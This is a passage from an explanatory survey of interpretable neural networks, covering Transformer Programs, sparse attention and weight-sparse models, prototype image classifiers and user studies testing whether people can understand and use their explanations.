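| Output of the first head | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |

The first head uses position as both query and key. Its rule matches each position with the one before it, so the head copies the previous token into a new slot. The second head uses the token as its query and the first head's output as its key. At position 7 the token is "a", so the second head matches position 2, where the first head wrote "a", and copies the token there, which is 1. If the last letter were new, the second head would have no match and would copy the start marker, which the final classifier could translate into "unknown".

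In the Python version, the rule for this letter is a single condition: if the token is "a", match positions where the first head's output is "a". The code therefore shows what value each head copied and why it read from that position.

### Training and conversion into code

With ten values per variable, even one head has 10^10 possible matching rules. The first head also chooses its query, key and value from two variables each, which makes 80 billion combinations. Friedman and colleagues gave every option a probability and trained these probabilities with Gumbel-softmax, lowering the temperature from 3.0 to 0.01. They then kept the most probable option for each choice.

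Transformer Programs have two other kinds of component for harder tasks. Counting heads add up values over all matching positions instead of copying from one. Feed-forward layers read two variables and output a third, so each layer is a lookup table, with k² entries when both inputs are categories with k possible values. The program ends with an ordinary linear classifier, whose weights are a table of numbers and not part of the readable rules.

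The converted code computes the same function as the trained network with hard choices, which is a stronger guarantee than a post-hoc approximation gives. For example, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, used a language model to write Python programs that imitate attention heads in existing models of up to about three billion weights. At best, the median overlap between the programs' attention patterns and the real heads' patterns was 70%. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by an average of at least 16%.

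### Accuracy and program length

Friedman and colleagues tested seven small tasks from the RASP work, with sequences of up to 16 tokens for the bracket tasks and eight for the others. They reported the share of output positions that were correct. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained new programs on the same tasks and also counted how often the whole answer was correct. The table shows the best program from each group and its length after automatic shortening.

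| Task | Example | Positions right, Friedman and colleagues | Lines of code, Friedman and colleagues | Whole answers right, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count each token | abbc → 1221 | 100.0% | 160 | 100.0% |
| Sort | cbab → abbc | 99.8% | 635 | 100.0% |
| Reverse | abbc → cbba | 99.8% | 713 | 99.8% |
| Check brackets, one type |()) → PTPTF | 99.3% | 892 | 98.6% |
| Check brackets, two types | labels as above | 99.1% | 733 | 95.8% |
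| Count tokens with equal counts | abbc → 2112 | 98.4% | 423 | 97.5% |
| Rank tokens by frequency | abbc → bac | 75.7% | 666 | 16.5% |

In the bracket tasks, T marks a string that is balanced so far, P one that could still become balanced, and F an invalid one. Accuracy per position and accuracy on whole answers differ most on frequency ranking, where the program by Lee and colleagues got 82.9% of positions right but only 16.5% of whole answers.

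Standard transformers did better than Transformer Programs on most of these tasks. The exceptions were the two counting tasks, probably because the counting heads suit those tasks. Without counting heads, accuracy on the simpler one fell to 83.2%.

### Longer inputs

Both kinds of network became less accurate when Friedman and colleagues doubled the sequence length and vocabulary size from 8 to 16, but Transformer Programs declined much faster. In the worst case, they fell more than 50 points behind.

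The main cause seems to be training. A program with two layers and one head per layer can reverse a sequence of any length, but models trained from a random start did not learn it. On the larger version of the task, two-layer models got only 23–24% of positions right. When the researchers set the correct variables and matching rules by hand and trained the rest, accuracy in three runs was 99.9%, 99.9% and 80.8%. Leaving only the second head's matching rule to training lowered accuracy to between 18.5% and 40.3%, while leaving the lookup table's choice of variables to training gave 94–95%.

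Accuracy can also fall when soft choices become hard. Lee and colleagues trained a model to add one- and two-digit numbers. Partway through training, while its choices were still blends, the model got 90.5% of answers completely right, but the code extracted from it then got 14.2% right. By the end of training, when the choices were nearly hard, accuracy was 56.1%. This fits Niculae and colleagues' results, in which smooth blends predicted well but were worse at recovering the correct hidden choices.

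### What a reader can learn from the code

The code is most useful for tracing a particular mistake. Lee and colleagues gave their counting program seven copies of the token "4", and it answered 6 at every position. The code showed that a head had counted to seven correctly, but the classifier had no label for 7 because no training example had a count of 7. They retrained five models with more examples of large counts. The task was small enough that they could test all 335,922 possible inputs instead of estimating accuracy from a sample, and all five models answered every input correctly.

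The frequency-ranking program made a less obvious mistake. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the answer should be 4, 3, 1, but the program returned 4, 4, 1. The table shows the scores for the second place in the answer.

| Source of the score | Answer "3" | Answer "4" |
|---|---|---|
| All other variables | 15.89 | 15.80 |
| One head's count of 4s | −8.58 | −1.45 |
| Total | 7.31 | 14.35 |

The head counted the 4s correctly, but the classifier's weights turned that count into strong evidence against the right answer. The contribution scores are like those of a class activation map, except that each belongs to a named variable computed by code.

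Understanding a whole program is much harder. The frequency-ranking programs that Lee and colleagues studied each have more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components, and they did not work out the full algorithm. Friedman and colleagues found that a sorting program of about 300 lines relied on many partial rules. For example, one head matches a 1 when the program fills the first places and a 4 when it fills later ones, and each match raises that digit's score. Friedman and colleagues describe the learned programs as a mixture of brittle heuristics and sensible strategies.

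### Names and topics in real text

Friedman and colleagues also trained programs to label people, places and organisations in news sentences of up to 32 words. The best program had an F1 score of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer and 66.2 for always giving a word its most common label. The standard transformer is a weak baseline because it was small and its only pretrained part was its word vectors. BERT scores above 90 on the full dataset.

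The table shows accuracy on four text-classification tasks. The bag-of-words model ignores word order.

| Task | Bag of words | Standard transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 74.8% | 88.6% | 85.6% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.9% |
| Subjective or objective | 92.6% | 92.3% | 93.0% |
| News topic | 89.6% | 91.7% | 90.8% |

Attention gave a large benefit only on the first task. On the sentiment and subjectivity tasks, a model without any attention did about as well, so those results are weak evidence about whether hard attention can replace soft attention.

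The features in these programs are not tied to particular classes. In the program for names, one head copies a variable from the previous word. One value of that variable covers a group of words including "at", "In" and "Saturday", and it raises the score for "location". Every class can use the same variable with its own weight, so evidence becomes specific to a class only in the final classifier, as in BLADE.

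### Later programs with discrete attention

In *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) tried to improve training by shifting gradually from Gumbel-softmax to a version of sparsemax. They also let heads blend the matching rule with a graded score for each position, which makes the heads more flexible but harder to read. On frequency ranking, accuracy per position rose from 76.4% to 80.8%, and the number of active rules fell by a third. On the harder counting task, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 91.8%. But Friedman and colleagues had reached 98.4% on that task with the original method, so the 66.8% baseline may have come from an unlucky run.

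Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the improvement on frequency ranking. Their implementation of the adaptive method averaged 65.0% over five random starts, compared with 81.8% for the original. Longer inputs also remained difficult. Lai-Dang and colleagues' model got only 59.4% of positions right when reversing sequences of up to 16 tokens with a vocabulary of 16.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, produced much shorter programs by changing what the slots hold. In their Discrete Transformer, each slot holds a single number instead of a category. Attention heads copy numbers from one position, and small networks combine two numbers at a time. After training, one procedure checks whether each head follows a simple pattern, such as "copy the previous value", and another searches for a formula that matches each small network. For a task that asks whether exactly one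 of the last two bits is 1, the extracted code simplifies to

y_t = x_t + x_(t−1) − 2 x_t x_(t−1)

which is exactly right for bits. The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers. On a task that simulates motion in a magnetic field, accuracy was only 2%. Zhang and colleagues had excluded tasks whose rules their formula search could not express, so the success rate applies to problems chosen to suit the method. They also warn that combining information from many positions may require more layers as the input grows, because each head copies from only one.

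### Sparse attention in language models

*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) describes whether such discrete programs can handle ordinary language as an open question. In the language model it examined, attention at each position typically spread over two or three tokens. Sparse attention is a less strict alternative in which a head may read several positions, but training penalises each one it uses.

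*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) applies such a penalty to already trained language models. Explaining the models' behaviour on the tasks studied then took up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that this training keeps performance close to the original. The rest of the network is unchanged, so a reader can see more easily which positions a head reads but still has to work out what the vectors at those positions contain.

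### Removing connections instead

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) kept soft attention but set most of the network's weights to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix, about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of components, that could still do the task when everything else was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head uses the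 first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output. These features are also general, since they describe the code and do not belong to particular output classes.

Making a model of fixed size sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

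All of these readable models are tiny by current standards. The Transformer Programs handle at most 64 words at a time and have dozens of components. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to exceed tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They hope to build interpretable models as capable as GPT-3, a 2020 language model with thousands of times as many weights (175 billion).

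## Whether people can use the parts

In most of the examples so far, the researchers who built or studied a network also interpreted its parts. Researchers rarely test whether other people can use such parts. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) cites an estimate that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI test their explanations with people.

Existing tests often mix up three abilities. Suppose a heatmap highlights the red wing patch of a Red-winged Blackbird. Most people can see which spot the map marks. Naming the feature the network responds to is harder, because it may be only the patch's colour, shape or position. It is harder still to predict what the model will do if someone paints the patch black.

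### Recognising traits in Prompt-CAM's heatmaps

Chowdhury and colleagues tested Prompt-CAM with 35 people who had no prior knowledge of the models. The participants saw heatmaps for four photographs, each of a different bird species, along with the traits that the CUB dataset lists for each bird. They ticked the traits that the heatmaps seemed to highlight. On average, they recognised 60.5% of the traits with Prompt-CAM, compared with 39.1% with TesNet and 30.4% with ProtoConcepts, both prototype methods.

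People could therefore match Prompt-CAM's highlighted regions to words more often than those of the other two methods. But the list supplied the names of the traits, and every trait on it belonged to the bird in the photograph. A participant who ticked every box would have scored 100%, so a map that covered the whole bird could have scored higher than a more precise one. All three methods had classified all four photographs correctly, so the test could not show whether the maps help people notice mistakes.

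Recognising a trait also doesn't tell a person how the model will behave. A map may highlight an orange belly when the prediction depends on the belly's shape, or on information that the transformer copied there from elsewhere in the image. To test this, researchers would have to ask people what the model will predict after someone recolours the belly. Chowdhury and colleagues removed a blackbird's wing patch and saw the prediction change, but did not ask participants to predict the result.

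### Naming a part without a list

People have to work out for themselves what a prototype match means. Elhadri and colleagues point out that a similarity score doesn't show whether colour, shape or both made two patches similar. A vision-language model could describe the match in words, but its description might not reflect the features the prototype network used.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 participants described two features that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, had extracted from the image model DINO. One feature responded to leafless branches and the other to bodies of water. For each feature, participants also looked at ten photographs and rated how strongly they expected it to respond in each of 16 regions. A description as vague as "nature" would lead to poor predictions.

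Participants spent an average of 25 minutes on the two features. At that pace, one person would need over 400 hours for the 2,000 prototypes in ProtoPNet's bird model. The researchers discarded responses from people whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague, so the remaining responses overstate how well people can name features.

A name is useful only if the part keeps its meaning from image to image. In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) learned parts without class labels or text, and they report that a user study confirmed the parts were consistent. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lets people fix inconsistent prototypes. Users flag a prototype that seems to mix two things, sort its patches into two groups, and then judge whether the two resulting prototypes are more consistent than the original.

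### Similar to the network but not to people

ProtoPNet's explanations rely on the assumption that patches the network scores as similar also look similar to people. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether patches that look different to people can score as similar, and whether patches that look alike can score as different.

They first took photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly and searched for changes that would make a prototype match the wrong place, altering each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph but the stomach in the altered one, with an even higher score. The predicted species stayed the same. They tried this on the five best-matching prototypes in each of 200 photographs. With a ResNet-18 inside ProtoPNet, they succeeded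 with at least one prototype in 99.5% of the photographs.

Such changes require deliberate manipulation, but the other experiment used ordinary image compression. Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves traces that people barely notice. ProtoPNet with a ResNet-18 then classified 80.2% of test photographs correctly when those of the same 100 species were compressed, but only 44.8% when none were. The photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so if the two groups had about the same number of test photographs, accuracy on the first 100 species must have fallen by about 71 points.

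The network had learned to use compression artifacts as evidence of a bird's species, but its explanations showed only one bird's head next to another's. A person could identify the part correctly and still be wrong about how the network would respond to a cleaner copy of the photograph.

Hoffmann and colleagues also tested repairs. Training on deliberately altered images reduced the success rate of the first attack from 99.5% to 34.0%, but it also lowered accuracy on normal photographs from 75.8% to 56.3%. Compression was easier to deal with. When they compressed training images at random, regardless of species, accuracy was 74.7% with compressed test photographs and 76.3% with uncompressed ones. The similarity scores became more stable, but not completely stable.

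A later prototype network, PIP-Net, includes this kind of repair in its training. According to *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023), PIP-Net learns to give two altered versions of an image the same prototype scores, and compression can be one of the alterations. This training protects only against the kinds of changes its designers included.

### Misplaced trust in HIVE

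Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 studies with 50 people each to test whether explanations help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. They compared Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. Most participants knew little about machine learning. The researchers hid the class names so that participants would have to rely on the explanations.

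In one task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the class they thought was correct, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The table gives the results for bird photographs.

| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct class picked when the model was right | Correct class picked when the model was wrong |
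|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not reported |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not reported |

With every method, participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. BagNet and ProtoPNet helped somewhat, with participants accepting right predictions 18 to 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones. With Grad-CAM, the difference was only 5 points. When participants could compare four explanations, they did best with Grad-CAM if the model was right. When the model was wrong, they did little better than guessing.

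Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust even wrong predictions. Their experiment doesn't fully establish this, because no group saw the predictions without explanations, and people might accept most predictions anyway. A study of fetal ultrasound included that comparison by having ten clinicians estimate how far along a pregnancy was, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with its explanation too. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of prototype models in medical imaging, found only one other study that tested such explanations with people.

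The results for BagNet also show that an exact explanation can be hard to read. BagNet predicts the class whose heatmap has the largest total, so the maps contain everything needed to work out its prediction. Yet when Kim and colleagues asked participants which of four classes BagNet had predicted, participants chose correctly only 50.4% of the time when BagNet was right about the bird and 30.0% when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that the maps for the leading classes look much the same to people. For example, if two maps had totals of 12.1 and 11.8, a person comparing shades of red could not easily tell which total was larger.

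For ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, participants also rated how similar each image patch looked to its prototype. Their ratings had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's scores (0.06). The result for ProtoPNet is less clear. Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation, but their p-values fit a test with only ten data points. In one of the two tasks, the rank correlation had a strength of 0.52 in the expected direction, so the test could have missed a real relationship.

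*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that participants in HIVE had to rate vague qualities on too fine a scale and couldn't see the similarity scores that prototype models use. Leaving out the scores may have made ProtoPNet look less useful than it is. But if participants had seen them, they could have picked the class with the highest scores without examining the patches.

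Participants wanted explanations despite getting little help from them. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would choose it. The average answers were 6.2 points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. Participants rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, but lowered this to 3.5 after seeing their results.

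### How many words people need

Text rationales are easier to test because people need no special knowledge to judge a film review. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a selector and predictor that keep a fixed share of each review. They then showed 110 people either the selected words or random words from the same reviews and asked whether the full review was positive or negative. No participant saw the same review twice.

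When participants saw 10% of a review's words, they were right 61% of the time with the model's selection and 63% with random words. Shen and colleagues report a statistically significant difference at this length, but their test compares the average answer, positive or negative, rather than how often people were right. The safer conclusion is that such short rationales did not help. At 40% of the words, the model's selection was clearly better, with F1 scores of 0.80 for negative reviews and 0.81 for positive ones, compared with 0.70 and 0.71 for random words. Longer selections brought little further improvement.

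These results are evidence against the length penalties that many rationale models use, since the few words a predictor needs can be too few for a reader. Label leakage may be the reason, but a simpler possible explanation is that people need the surrounding words to understand a phrase.

The study by Shen and colleagues doesn't show that longer rationales help people predict the model. It used only reviews that the model had classified correctly, so anyone who recognised the sentiment also got the model's answer right. A study would have to include the model's mistakes to distinguish predicting the model from recognising the sentiment.

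*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* describes the reverse test, in which two people guess the sentiment of a text with the selected words covered by asterisks. If the selected words contain all the evidence, the guesses should be right about half the time. This checks whether the selected words are complete for a human reader, but the model may still rely on different words.

### InterpretCC and the teachers' ratings

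*Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability through Global Mixture of Experts* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) presents InterpretCC, a family of models designed for people who have to act on a prediction, such as teachers with struggling students. In the feature gating version, a selector reads all the features of a case and uses Gumbel-softmax to give each one a gate value. The model discards features below a threshold, so the number it keeps can vary from case to case, and a predictor classifies the case from the rest. On data about students in online courses, the model used about 10% of the 45 features.

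The other version, group routing, selects whole groups of features, such as all those that measure how regularly a student works. A person or a language model defines the groups in advance. Each group has its own small network, and the output is

G_1 f_1(group 1) + … + G_K f_K(group K)

where f_i is the network for group i and G_i is its weight. If G_i is zero, the group has no direct effect on the output.

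The table compares both versions with an ordinary network. For the four online courses, the task is to predict which students will pass. The table gives balanced accuracy for these courses, which is the average of the accuracies for students who pass and students who fail.

| Task | Ordinary network | Feature gating | Group routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course DSP | 82.8% | 90.8% | 84.9% |
| Course Geo | 73.0% | 71.9% | 81.6% |
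| Course HWTS | 73.9% | 82.9% | 78.3% |
| Course VA | 74.9% | 77.8% | 72.1% |
| Breast cancer | 89.7% | 78.2% | 94.9% |
| News topics | 89.9% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| Film-review sentiment | 91.1% | 88.2% | 91.8% |

InterpretCC's feature gating lost 11.5 points on breast cancer and about 3 to 4 on the two text tasks, so Swamy and colleagues are too generous to it when they conclude that InterpretCC doesn't compromise on performance. Group routing did better, but the table shows only its best grouping for each task. On the Geo course, another grouping reached just 69.6%. The researchers trained each model only three times, so even fairly large differences may be due to chance.

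Swamy and colleagues say that with InterpretCC, a teacher can be told that the model used two aspects of a student's behaviour and nothing else. This is true of the predictor, but the selector reads every feature, so label leakage remains possible. They deliberately leave the selector unexplained because they think users can't act on the reasons for its choices.

In the InterpretCC user study, 56 teachers saw predictions for four students, each with a short text and a graph. The teachers compared InterpretCC with two other interpretable models: NAM, which adds up a separate score for each feature, and SENN, which scores concepts it has learned. They rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The overall scores were 3.78 for InterpretCC's feature gating, 3.41 for its group routing, 3.38 for SENN and 3.20 for NAM. Feature gating scored highest for usefulness, trustworthiness and help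 in giving feedback to students, while the teachers found SENN's explanations the most complete.

These ratings show which explanations teachers prefer, but not whether teachers can use them, because no teacher had to predict the model's output or find an error. HIVE's participants rated their own understanding lower after they saw their scores. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that presentation may also have affected the ratings, because they had substantially reworked the NAM and SENN explanations for readers without technical training.

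### Predicting the model from its parts

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses a task called forward simulation, in which people learn to predict how a model will classify new inputs. *EPIC* (2025) uses an easier version, in which participants saw explanations for a model's two leading classes and guessed which class it had chosen. They did better than chance. Neither task requires people to predict what would happen if a part of the input changed.

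A person can predict the effect of a change only if the displayed scores reflect what the model does. Tomczyk and colleagues tested this by replacing the pixels of a part with a plain colour. A transformer-based ProtoPNet still gave its parts 84% of their original evidence after the replacement. A user who covered a bird's head and expected the "head" score to disappear would be wrong, because most of that evidence came from elsewhere in the image.

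Their own model, IsoPartFormer, divides an object into six parts and processes each one separately. Its logit is an exact sum of scores for single parts and pairs of parts. The model kept only 6% of the evidence after the same change. On CUB it reached 91.9% accuracy, compared with 92.6% when the parts could exchange information freely.

Tomczyk and colleagues then ran a pilot study with 33 people, using tasks adapted from HIVE. The table also includes a computed measure, the rank correlation between each part's claimed contribution and the actual effect of removing it. PDiscoFormer and ProtoViT are earlier part-based transformers. The last column averages the accuracies for right and wrong predictions, so guessing would score 50%.

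| Explanation | Claimed and actual effects, correlation | Picked the true species | Picked the model's prediction | Judged whether the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 0.94 | 43.4% | 51.5% | 53.4% |
| ProtoViT | 0.11 | 39.4% | 46.5% | 54.7% |
| PDiscoFormer | 0.34 | 25.3% | 33.3% | 50.8% |
| Grad-CAM | not measured | 40.4% | 38.4% | 64.6% |

IsoPartFormer's scores predict the effect of removing a part far better than those of the other part-based models, but this helped people little. Its lead in helping participants pick the true species was statistically significant only over PDiscoFormer. Participants were better at judging whether the model was correct with Grad-CAM than with IsoPartFormer. With IsoPartFormer, they accepted 59% of the model's wrong predictions, about the same share as HIVE's participants had accepted with BagNet.

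Tomczyk and colleagues suggest that faithful explanations make a model easier to anticipate. Their column for the model's prediction shows how often participants' answers matched the model's, but this is weak support because they asked participants to name the true species, not to predict the model's answer. HIVE asked about the true species and the model's prediction separately.

Such results also depend on the setup. When the model was right, people using Grad-CAM picked the true species 49% of the time in this study, compared with 71% in HIVE. Both studies took their photographs from CUB, but they used different photographs, models and participants.

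IsoPartFormer would be well suited to testing directly whether people can predict the effect of a change. Tomczyk and colleagues replaced one part of an object with the same part from an object of another class. On the fine-grained datasets, the score for that part then favoured the new class in 57–80% of cases, while the scores for the other parts hardly changed. A person who understood the explanation should be able to predict both results, but the pilot study did not ask participants to do so.
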